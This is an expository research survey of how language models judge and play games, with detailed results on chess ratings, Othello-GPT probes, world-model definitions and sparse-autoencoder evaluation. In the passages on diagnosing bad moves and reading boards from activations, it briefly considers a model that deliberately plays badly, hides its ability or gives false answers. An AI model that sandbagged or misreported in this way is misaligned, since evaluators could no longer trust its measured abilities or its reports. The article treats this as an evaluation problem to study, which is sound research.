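A language model's estimate of who is winning can also be tested separately from its choice of moves. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* does this for whole games, mostly unfamiliar variants of tic-tac-toe. For the 78 games with an estimated value under perfect play, the researchers counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within 0.5 of that value, on a scale from −1 to +1.

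GPT-5 and o3, which reasoned before answering, were accurate for 88% and 83% of the games, respectively. People who had never played the games reached 69%. GPT-4, when it answered without writing out any reasoning, reached 60%, barely better than the 57% reached by a program that simulated both players moving at random and averaged the results.

These scores concern only the starting position. A model could correctly label a game a first-player win and still be unable to produce the winning moves.

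### How well general models play chess

For full games of chess, researchers rely on the results of games and on engine estimates. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament between 11 general models available in February 2026, in which each pair played 40 games. The models received the current position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves and no tools. After an illegal move, a model had three more attempts, and it lost the game if they all failed.

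The team turned the results into Elo ratings, a scale on which a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about 91%. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 1325. Gemini 3 Flash had 1297, OpenAI's o3 had 1009, GPT-5.2 had 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes the Gemini 3 scores as a significant improvement over the previous generation.

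These numbers do not correspond to human ratings, because the team set the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero. In ChessArena, the best language model, o3, finished 272 points behind Maia-1100, an engine designed to play like an average amateur. In Game Arena, Gemini 3 Pro leads o3 by 316 points. The two rating systems differ, but the comparison suggests that the best models of early 2026 had reached about the level of an average amateur. All of these models now have successors, which may be stronger.

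Ratings of this kind also need constant upkeep, since a new model has to play the others before it can be rated. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a scheduler that assigns more games to pairs whose order is still uncertain, and reports that it needed about 62% fewer games. A model's optimal-move rate on a fixed set of solved positions can be measured without any opponents.

Game Arena's other records give some idea of where the weaker models fail. Stockfish's estimates put the models roughly level in the opening, but they differed more in the middle of the game. The Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 consistently needed more than five per game, mostly in the second half. One common error was leaving the king in check.

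### Three causes of a bad move

A researcher can change one condition at a time to tell whether a bad move comes from losing track of the board, weak search or a different goal.

An illegal move is evidence that a model has lost track of the board, though it can also come from a mistake about the rules. Counting illegal moves misses many errors, because a model that is wrong about the position can still make a legal move. Direct questions about the position catch more of them. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested general models on where the pieces stood, which moves were legal and what the board would look like after several moves. The rules of chess determined the correct answers. GPT-5 got 97% of these questions right, but it sometimes invented pieces when working on harder problems. Adding a list of the pieces to the prompts raised overall scores significantly, so part of what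 looked like poor chess reasoning was a failure to read the board correctly.

ChessArena isolates the same cause by presenting identical positions in two ways. The model either saw the current board or had to reconstruct it from the moves in a long conversation. With no list of legal moves in either version, o3's share of legal moves was 98.0% when it saw the board and 86.9% when it had to reconstruct it. The share of its moves in Stockfish's top three fell from 62.0% to 43.5%, and DeepSeek-R1's share of legal moves fell from 82.5% to 44.6%. The best move was the same in both versions, so the drops reflect the difficulty of keeping track of the game.

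To measure weak search, a researcher can keep the position fixed and vary how much the model calculates. Rada and Lisý did this in tic-tac-toe, where GPT-5 nano's optimal-move rate rose from 73.1% at low reasoning effort to 88.0% at high effort, while its output grew from about 1,100 to 7,200 tokens per move. Extra reasoning can also help a model read the board, so the comparison isolates search better if the prompt already lists the pieces.

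Solved distances to checkmate can also help test whether a model's mistakes come from stopping its search too soon. When Haque and colleagues gave the strong version of Leela 400 search steps in queen-against-rook endings, the remaining mistakes occurred only in positions where the relevant checkmate was many moves away, as one would expect if the search stopped too soon. If a model's value loss were just as high when mate was two moves away, limited search depth would be a less likely explanation.

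None of the four measures distinguishes a model that plays badly from one that is pursuing a different goal. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues faced this problem in poker, where a model might play cautiously to protect its chips or play for entertainment, so they told the models to maximise their expected winnings.

A score well below chance is informative because ignorance alone should lower a player's score only to about chance. After a corner opening in tic-tac-toe, a random player has a 1 in 8 chance of choosing a reply that holds the draw, and about a 1 in 800 chance of failing fifty times in a row. A model that failed that often would almost certainly have a systematic reason, but the reason might be innocent, such as a habit of answering a corner with another corner, which always loses against perfect play.

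The researcher can then repeat the positions with an explicit instruction to play for the best result. If the model now takes the centre, it already had the ability, and the original prompt or the goal it suggested probably caused the earlier choice. If it still chooses a corner, a false belief about the game becomes more likely, although a model hiding its ability could also ignore the instruction. The model's written reasoning may not show which explanation is right. Wen and colleagues found cases where GPT-5 analysed a position correctly and then gave a different, worse move as its answer. A tablebase would record the same value loss for that mistake as for deliberate bad play.

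## Reading the board from a model's activations

A researcher who suspects that a model has lost track of the board can ask it where the pieces are, but a model that plays badly on purpose could also give false answers. If the researcher has access to the model's activations, they can look for the board there instead. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact, such as the contents of a square, from the activations.

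Most of this work concerns Othello-GPT, a model trained only on Othello moves. The correct board state can be computed from the rules, so researchers don't need a solution of the game to check what they read from the activations.

### Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at E3, which traps the white disc on E4 and turns it black. White answers at F3, which traps the same disc along a diagonal and turns it white again. The disc on E4 has changed colour twice, but the game record, "E3, F3", doesn't include E4.

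Othello-GPT receives only records like this. Its vocabulary has 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can move, and it gets no information about which squares are neighbours. *Emergent World Representations* trained one version to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games.

On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers retrained the model without games that open at C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the test games was still only 0.02%.

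Training on random games doesn't reward a model for ranking good moves above bad ones. After Black opens at E3, White has three legal replies: D3, F3 and F5. All three are equally common in random games, so the best possible prediction gives each a probability of one third, even if one of them is a blunder. Someone who picked moves from these predictions would play about as well as a random player.

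The researchers then trained linear and nonlinear probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be right 53% of the time. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

The linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer of the random-game model, not much better than the roughly 27% for probes on an untrained network. The best nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7%.

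As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains in an overview of the evidence, the nonlinear result could arise because a powerful probe works out the board itself from a list of moves stored in the activations. The untrained network's activations also carry some information about the moves, yet nonlinear probes misread about 26% of its squares. This is only partial evidence against that explanation, because training might store the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use. Stronger evidence came from overwriting the board that the probe had found, which changed the model's predictions to fit the new board.

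### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes can read the board after all. They used the same random-game model but labelled each disc "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. After "E3", it is White's turn, so the black disc on E5 is "yours". After "F3", it is Black's turn, so the same disc, still black, is "mine".

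With these labels, linear probes were 90.9% accurate at the earliest layer and 99.6% accurate at the best one. With black and white labels, they never got above about 75% on the same test games.

A little algebra shows how relabelling could make so much difference. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t have the same sign. Suppose the activations contain m and t separately. A linear probe can then compute a·m + b·t + d for some fixed a, b and d, and answer "black" when the total is positive. To be right in all four cases, it needs

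- a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0 for the two cases in which the disc is black
- a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0 for the two cases in which it is white.

Adding the first pair gives d > 0, and adding the second gives d < 0, so no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can combine m and t to recover the colour. The earlier nonlinear probes were therefore probably translating from one labelling to the other, and the two sets of results are compatible.

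This also makes it less likely that the probe, rather than the model, is working out the board, since a weighted sum cannot replay a game. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the result holds even against a baseline credited with everything that can be predicted without flipping any discs.

Nanda and colleagues found other signs that the network uses relative labels. Othello-GPT is a transformer, so it has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves. Some of these heads draw only on moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only on the opponent's. Linear probes could also detect which discs the latest move had flipped.

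The colour labels seem to be represented in a similar way on every square. An ordinary linear probe learns separate weights for each square and label. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats square and colour as separate concepts and combines them. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared the two kinds of probe in *From States to Dynamics*. The combined probe needed 58% as many weights and was almost as accurate, at 99.2% against 99.4%.

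From about the middle of the game, however, the network often has the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use shortcuts late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions at that stage, so the board seems to be one of several things it uses to predict moves.

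### Other networks and chess

A probe can also find a board representation that the network does not use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained Othello networks with one to eight layers. The one-layer network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and probes read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger networks, but its choice of moves did not depend on that board. A four-layer network with one attention head did use its board, much as the full-size model did.

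Other researchers repeated the Othello experiment with seven families of language model, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They trained some models from scratch and used others already trained on ordinary text. They were concerned that the earlier results might be a by-product of probing, but concluded that these models also learn the layout of the board. This extends the finding to general language models, though only after further training on Othello moves.

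Linear probes can also read the board from chess models, including one that Adam Karvonen published in 2024. Chess is a harder test of whether a model has learned the rules. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested a large set of models trained on chess games by searching for sequences of legal moves that would lead a model to predict an illegal one. They found such sequences for every model, so none was sound, in the sense of always predicting legal moves. Some choices of training method and data did make the models much more reliable.

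### One board, two histories

A high share of legal predictions can be misleading even without an adversary. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which play continues after four in a row until the board is full. A program that gives all seven columns equal probability uses no information about the board, yet its predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions if each column has room for 1,000 discs. Two boards may allow the same next moves and differ only in which moves are legal much later.

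Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole continuations. They counted a model as accepting a continuation if it gave every move in it a probability above 1%. Their compression test uses two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, after which a model should accept the same continuations. Their distinction tests use sequences that lead to different boards, and check whether the model recognizes which continuations are legal on only one of them. In a detour test, they occasionally replaced the model's move with another legal move and let the model continue.

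They applied these tests to both original versions of Othello-GPT. The first two rows below come from *Emergent World Representations* and the rest from Vafa and colleagues.

| Measure | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal top predictions | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Squares misread by the best nonlinear probe | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 0.00 |
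| Distinguishing continuations found (1 is perfect) | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Fully legal games with no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Fully legal games with 10% random detours | 97% | 5% |

The championship model treats identical boards differently depending on how the game reached them. On existing measures, it already made far more illegal predictions than the other model and had a less readable board, so Vafa and colleagues somewhat overstate the similarity when they say those measures made the two models look similar. The new tests show a much larger gap.

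The zero needs careful interpretation, however, because the test is strict and its boards came from random games, which were unfamiliar to a model trained on expert play. The test samples 30 complete continuations for each pair of sequences, and a single disagreement gives the pair a score of zero. With 40 moves left in the game, that means 1,200 moves to check. If the model treated each move consistently 99.9% of the time, and errors were independent, it would still fail about 70% of pairs.

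Neither point explains away the championship model's weakness, because the random-game model passed the same test almost perfectly and the detours show that the weakness has practical consequences. The cause is unclear, since the championship model was trained on a different kind of game and on fewer than one hundredth as many games. A model trained only on expert play may miss much of the game, but a fair test would compare models trained on equal numbers of expert and random games.

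General language models can be inconsistent in the same way. Vafa and colleagues asked several of them to solve puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression, because it often accepted a statement after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. This is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to models trained on games, although GPT-4 is now old.

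### Why training produces a board

Othello-GPT is trained only to predict the next move, and many discs don't affect which moves are legal next. It is not obvious why this training would lead the model to represent those discs.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify three ways in which a feature can develop at a given point in a sequence:

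- **Direct learning:** the feature improves the prediction of the next move.
- **Pre-caching:** the feature helps with predictions further ahead, which can draw on it through attention.
- **Circuit sharing:** the network uses the same weights at every point in the sequence, so a calculation that is useful at one point also runs at others.

To study pre-caching, they compared ordinary training with myopic training, in which errors in later predictions don't adjust the calculations made at earlier positions. The myopic models failed to learn an artificial task that required two successive steps of attention. On simple children's stories, prediction loss (lower is better) was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. Yet most of the grammatical features tested were about as easy to read from either model, so pre-caching appears to matter more for some kinds of information than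 others.

Rofin and colleagues trained a model on random Othello games in the ordinary way, then repeated the training and estimated how much each part of the training signal contributed to the model's representation of the board. Direct learning helped the model represent squares that affected the next legal moves. For the other squares, its contribution was indistinguishable from zero, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both helped. Probes read the first group of squares more accurately at every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

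This helps explain a second objection to the claim that these networks learn the board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained network adapts to a new task. They randomly labeled each Othello board 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer whenever two move sequences lead to the same board, and should not consistently give the same answer for different boards.

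The Othello models had only a weak tendency to do this. They tended to group boards by their legal next moves, even when the discs were different. Rofin and colleagues' result suggests that this happens because the training signal is strongest for the parts of the board that affect the next move. A probe can still read information about the other discs, but the network doesn't necessarily rely on that information when it learns something new.

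### A procedure or a collection of rules

Probes show that the activations encode the board, but not how the network computes it. A simple program would start from the opening position and update the board after each move, for up to 60 moves. Othello-GPT cannot do this because it has only eight layers and, as Nanda and colleagues point out, transformers do not perform recursive computations.

In 2024, researchers analyzed the random-game model and concluded that it probably uses many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. They traced one rule to a particular neuron. If a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network towards labelling B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule can give the wrong answer, for example when B4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct it. The researchers also found 610 neurons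 that closely matched patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. They could not rule out that the network also contains a more general procedure.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Cao et al., 2025) automates the search for rule-based neurons by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, which expresses the neuron's behaviour as a set of conditions on the board. Neurons that detect whether a move would trap an opposing disc were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

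These results are good evidence that Othello-GPT has not learned one compact version of the rules that it applies everywhere. They are weaker evidence against a world model, because the network can assemble an accurate board from crude rules and still use that board to choose its moves. Any method that has to examine the whole board in a few parallel steps will also involve many local checks, so finding such checks does not necessarily mean that the network lacks a systematic method.

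The difference matters more for predicting failures. A single general rule for trapping discs should work equally well anywhere on the board, but a collection of separate rules could work almost everywhere and still fail on a pattern that was rare in training.

### Detecting broken rules

Cao and colleagues asked whether the activations also show when a move breaks the rules. They used the random-game model and divided illegal moves into three types. After Black's opening at E3, it is White's turn, and White could break the rules by

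- playing on an occupied square, such as E3
- playing on an empty square without trapping anything, such as A1
- playing a move that would be legal only for Black, such as C5.

The test data came from legal games with one illegal move substituted, so the rules determined the correct label in every case. The detection metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

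| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves | 0.94 |
| Change in activations, without labels | about 0.68 |
| The same measure, using the best of eight sparse autoencoders | about 0.75 |

The second detector measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next. This distance tended to be shorter than usual after an illegal move. The detector compares the four steps beginning at the suspect move with the four before it, so it can't score a move until some later moves have been played.

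The labelled probe is impressive, but the other two detectors would be hard to use in practice. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the detector that uses no labels caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. It scores about 50 moves in a game, so it would raise about 16 false alarms in a completely legal game.

The experimenters inserted the illegal moves that the network read, so the scores do not show whether the network's own mistakes can be detected from its activations. When the network generated 1,000 games by itself, 885 were legal throughout. The detectors could be tested on the other 115, which would be more useful for anyone hoping to catch a model's errors as it makes them.

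### Which definition of a world model survives

Some of the disagreement about Othello-GPT comes from different uses of the term "world model". The strictest definition, which Vafa and colleagues formalised in 2024, requires a model to accept every legal continuation of every legal sequence and no illegal ones. One mistake is enough to fail, so the model trained on random games fails despite its almost perfect scores. This is a useful ideal to measure against, but as a definition it would exclude nearly every neural network.

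*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) instead requires a non-trivial recovery of the hidden variables that produced the data. According to the paper, several sets of variables may fit the same data equally well. In Othello, for example, a board labelled "mine" and "yours" contains the same information as one labelled in black and white if you know whose turn it is. But recovery alone is too weak a criterion for many purposes, because the board can be read from the one-layer network's activations even though the network's predictions do not depend on it.

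Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, add the requirement of use. Suppose a network turns an input x into an output f(x). It uses a world model if the calculation can be split into two steps,

f(x) = g(h(x)),

where h(x) is a simplified description of the state of the world and g uses that description to produce the output. For Othello-GPT, x is the list of moves, h(x) is the board and f(x) is the prediction. They also require checks that the representation is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

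This definition holds up best. It doesn't require the network to compute the board with a single procedure, so the evidence for local rules doesn't count against it, and it doesn't require the network to rely on the whole board when learning a new task. The random-game model largely meets the definition, although some of its late-game predictions seem to bypass the full board. The case for the championship model is much weaker. A claim that a network has a world model should therefore specify the network and the games it was tested on.

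### Accurate rules and losing play

A general language model can also write its world model as a program, called a code world model. Researchers give the model a description of a game and some sample play, and it writes code that lists the legal moves, updates the board and checks whether the game is over. A conventional search program then uses this code to choose moves. Because the code represents the board explicitly, researchers don't need a probe to find it.

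Aguilar Martín (2026) tried this with models from the GPT-5 family in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. In Connect Four, search with the generated code won 29 games and lost one against the same language model choosing moves directly. Before using the code, Aguilar Martín checked it against the real rules on positions from random games and required 100% accuracy. For small games with complete descriptions, code that passed this check was also accurate in the positions the search visited.

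The check failed for a variant of a small war game in which the side with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent programs. Code that left it out could pass the check and still be more than 98% accurate in the positions reached during search. To measure the effect of the omission, Aguilar Martín ran 4,800 games with a hand-built program that played equivalently to such code. It scored 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both sides used the correct rules.

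The expected harm from this kind of omission is

c × (1 − r)^N,

where c is the cost of missing the rule, r is the share of random games in which it matters, and N is the number of games in the check. Here c is about 9 percentage points and r is 0.025. A check of 20 random games would miss the rule 60% of the time, but a check of 200 would miss it less than 1% of the time. If the rule mattered in only one random game in 10,000, even the larger check would miss it 98% of the time.

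The language models could translate rules from the description into code, but they did not infer the missing rule from play, even when shown more examples. Completing the description therefore worked better than adding data.

Choosing better test games can help too. Aguilar Martín built Beacon, a game with hidden information, and a deliberately faulty program for working out what the hidden state might be. The program made no errors in 8,156 checks on random play, then lost every game. Replacing one of 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted, competent program exposed four errors, enough to reject the faulty program.

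## Grading interpretability methods against a known board

Tools for reading activations can be wrong. Researchers can check their answers in Othello and chess because the rules determine what is on every square after each move. Most of these tests use small networks trained on a single game.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Much of an Othello board is easy to fill in without working out which discs have changed colour. Outside the four central squares, a square is empty if nobody has played there, and a disc often still belongs to the player who placed it. A linear probe that gets 74% of squares right may therefore have found less in the network than its accuracy suggests.

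*How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares each probe score with two reference points. The floor is the score that a classifier can reach from a stated set of simple inputs, without seeing the network's activations. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

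A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and 1 means it recovers everything the input determines. The calculation is the same as the chance correction for move scores, except that the baseline is a well-informed guesser instead of a random one.

In Othello the ceiling is 1, because the list of moves determines the board. The floor depends on what the simple inputs include. The richest version in the paper records who placed each disc and how long ago, but leaves out flips. After Black's first move, a board based on these inputs is wrong on only one square, where a white disc has just turned black. Over positions from random games, this floor is 0.80, with nearly all the empty squares and about 64% of the occupied ones correct.

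The linear probe for black, white and empty scores 0.74, which is below that floor:

(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

With the labels "mine", "yours" and empty, a linear probe on the same network scores 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, which is 92% of the possible improvement over that floor. The table shows how the normalised scores change as the floor uses more information.

| Information used for the floor | Floor | Black/white linear probe | Mine/yours linear probe |
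|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Also the last few moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80–0.81 | −0.30 | 0.92 |

The figure of −0.30 makes the black/white probe look worse than it is, because it compares a linear probe with a floor from a more flexible, nonlinear classifier. If the floor also comes from a linear classifier, it is 0.76 and the normalised score is −0.07. *How High Is 0.6?* also reports a more direct check, which gives a linear classifier the disc placements and then adds the activations. Adding them changes accuracy from 0.768 to 0.767 for black and white, and from 0.808 to 0.989 for "mine" and "yours". So the black/white probe adds nothing to a record of who played where, while the "mine"/"yours" probe recovers most of what the flips contribute.

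This result does little to weaken the original claim that Othello-GPT represents the board. The paper that introduced the model had already reported that linear probes did poorly, and it based the claim on nonlinear probes and on editing the activations. The new result shows only that a linear probe accuracy of 75% or 80% shouldn't be treated as partial evidence for the claim.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, the nonlinear black/white probe scores 0.89 and recovers only 45% of the headroom above the richest floor. This result calls for caution because the probe had only about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than in the original work. The original nonlinear probe misread 1.7% of squares, which would correspond to recovering about 90% of the same headroom, though this comparison is rough because the test positions differ.

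The normalised scores depend on the choice of floor. A program that guessed some of the flips by a rule of thumb would score above 0.80, leaving the probe less room to improve on the floor. The paper recommends choosing the simple inputs before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several floors where there is no obvious choice.

The same method is less exact for general language models, because nobody knows the ceiling. The paper sets it to 1 and compares published probes with classifiers that see only the wording:

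- Probes on two Llama-2 models predicted the coordinates of places in New York City with R² scores of 0.22 and 0.36, where 1 is perfect. Spelling alone gave 0.33.
- Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status were 94–98% accurate. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation was 92–98% accurate.
- Probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers, were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations. A classifier trained on the wording of the same comparisons was at chance.

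The accuracy of the truth probes is therefore good evidence that they reflect something the models represent. The New York and user probes may do so too, but their accuracy doesn't show it.

### How researchers grade a sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only what a researcher has decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder gets no labels. It rewrites an activation x, here a list of 512 numbers, as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

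x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a direction in activation space, each f is the strength of one feature, and b is a constant. The autoencoder has thousands of features, but it is trained to use few of them at once.

For ordinary text, researchers usually evaluate an autoencoder by counting how many features are active and checking how well the network still predicts when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. An autoencoder can do well on both measures even if people can't make sense of its features.

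Karvonen and colleagues added two measures based on the board. They trained over 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and over 500 on a chess network of the same design, which had learned from 16 million human games. They then listed yes-or-no facts about the board, 768 for chess (one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. They used activations only from positions where White was about to move, so "mine" always meant White's.

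Coverage measures whether single features match single facts. For each fact, the researchers find the feature that detects it best and record that feature's F1 score, which is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is how often the fact is true when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the fact is true. Coverage is the average of these best scores.

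Board reconstruction measures whether the features can together recover the position. Using 1,000 games, the researchers label each feature with every fact it signals with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 other games, they fill in the board from the labels of the active features and compute the F1 score of the reconstructed board.

Coverage and reconstruction can disagree widely. Suppose four features respond only to a knight on f3, each in a different quarter of the positions with a knight there. Each feature has perfect precision and 25% recall, so its F1 score is 0.40, and the coverage of that fact is also 0.40. Together the features identify every position with a knight on f3, so reconstruction of that fact is perfect.

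These are the best scores that Karvonen and colleagues report for each method:

| Measure | Autoencoder on an untrained network | Autoencoder on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders recover most of the board without being given any board states, and the low scores on untrained networks show that this depends on what the network learned. In Othello, a stricter comparison is the board computed without flipping any discs. It marks exactly the right squares as occupied, so its F1 score equals its accuracy on those squares. That is about 0.65, well below the reconstruction score of 0.95.

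Coverage is much lower, so many facts have no single feature that tracks them closely. The Othello labels are exact, but the coverage figure is probably too low because of an error in the scoring code. Cao and colleagues found that the code leaves out the empty squares but divides by 192 facts instead of 128, so even a perfect autoencoder would score only 0.667. If the published 0.52 came from the same calculation, the corrected figure is 0.78.

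Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on the usual measures, but the larger ones scored better on the board measures, as one would expect from their greater capacity.

### Nine features out of 180

Early in 2024, before those results appeared, another group had reported a much more discouraging one after training its own copy of Othello-GPT. The group considered 192 possible facts, covering whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held the player's own disc or held an opponent's disc. Linear probes could detect 180 of these with an AUROC above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing. Only 9 of those 180 could be detected to the same standard by a single feature of an autoencoder with 1,024 features.

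All nine detected whether a square was empty, which is easier than detecting whose disc is on it because it requires no knowledge of flips. The best feature for detecting whose disc was on a square did so for a corner, where discs can never change colour.

The number turned out to depend heavily on the set-up. After readers suggested changes, the group separated the autoencoder's encoding and decoding weights, tried earlier layers, and raised the total to 33. A follow-up on the same network kept the architecture and compared ways of limiting the number of active features:

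| Method of limiting active features | Facts detected, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| No limit | 1 |
| Standard penalty on total feature strength | 29 |
| Penalty that approximates the number of active features | 38 |
| Keep only the strongest features | 34 |
| Keep the strongest and shrink the others | 45 |

These figures come from informal searches over settings, so the ranking is only suggestive. But they show that "9 of 180" is the result for one autoencoder and should not be used to judge the whole method.

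The copy of Othello-GPT was also weaker than the original. It had trained on 640,000 games instead of 20 million, and about 5% of the moves it predicted were illegal. That weakness probably isn't the whole explanation, because another team saw very similar results on the original network.

The 9-of-180 result is also compatible with the high reconstruction scores. The count measures whether one feature can detect one fact, which is closer to coverage, and it ignores groups of features that identify a disc together. Karvonen and colleagues also used up to eight times as many features. Reconstruction shows whether the information survives in the autoencoder, while coverage and the count are more relevant to someone who hopes to find one feature for one concept and perhaps switch it off.

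### Comparing autoencoder designs

Researchers have since proposed many new designs, which can be compared using a known board. Karvonen and colleagues used their own measures to support p-annealing, a training method that gradually brings the penalty closer to a count of active features. It improved on the standard penalty and matched the coverage of gated autoencoders, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. Gated autoencoders need 50% more computation. Because the same team designed the method and the test, later comparisons by others are useful.

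Studies disagree on how much the design of a sparse autoencoder matters. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on the original Othello-GPT and found reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant difference on the board games between four other designs and the one it introduced, which nests small sets of features inside larger ones. The five designs had fairly similar peak scores.

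The number of active features may explain much of this. With default settings, the eight autoencoder types in the Othello comparison averaged from about 32 to 1,808 active features, so Cao and colleagues chose versions with similar numbers, between 184 and 260. The Matryoshka comparison tested each design over a range of settings, and most did best with 150 or fewer active features. A design can have a good peak score and still do badly at 200. The Othello comparison also mixed autoencoders trained on differently scaled activations, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

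Small networks may be a poor place to choose between autoencoder designs. The Matryoshka autoencoders got worse on the board games as the number of active features grew. The paper suggests this is partly because the chess network's activations have only 512 numbers, so 150 active features is already a large share of its capacity. The same number would be a much smaller share in the general language model used for the main experiments.

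### Whether the model uses the features on the list

All these scores start from a list a person wrote. If an autoencoder misses an item on the list, the autoencoder may have failed, or the network may not use that item. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions.

Editing the colours of individual discs in Othello-GPT's activations changes the moves it predicts, so an autoencoder that loses these colours has lost information the model uses to predict moves.

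An autoencoder may also keep the information but divide it differently. In the 9-of-180 experiment, one feature responded strongly to white discs on all five squares from F2 to F6. Long runs of one colour are common in Othello. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features, so it can favour one feature for a run over five for the separate discs, even if the network represents the discs separately. Low coverage can therefore result from the autoencoder's training.

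Adding more sophisticated concepts to the list brings other problems. Du, Hong and colleagues looked for features that track stable discs, which can never change colour again, in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025). They found some candidates, mostly in layers 2 to 4, but the results varied with the autoencoder's random seed. They acknowledge that the features might instead respond to simpler patterns at edges and corners.

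Their labels are also doubtful. As they describe the procedure, an occupied edge square counts as stable if it is next to a stable one, whatever the colours. Suppose Black holds the corner A1, White holds B1 and C1 is empty. The rule marks B1 as stable, but Black can flip it by playing at C1, so a program that applies the rule perfectly can still produce wrong labels.

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) started with the learned features and tested whether human descriptions could explain them. The network had trained on random games of Othello on a 6×6 board. Zhang wrote about 700 yes-or-no descriptions, covering the contents of squares, recent moves, flips and broader patterns, and fitted a decision tree on them to predict when each feature would be active.

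In the first layer, 35.8% of the autoencoder's features matched a tree almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99), compared with only 6.8% in the last layer. Many of the simplest features indicated that nobody had yet played on a particular square. Outside the centre, this is the same as the square being empty, so these features resemble the nine in the earlier report.

Zhang then tried random forests of 100 trees, which can capture more complicated rules. For 20% of the autoencoder's features, neither method reached an F1 score of 0.9. Zhang concludes that the main obstacle is the list of descriptions, because more powerful classifiers seldom helped.

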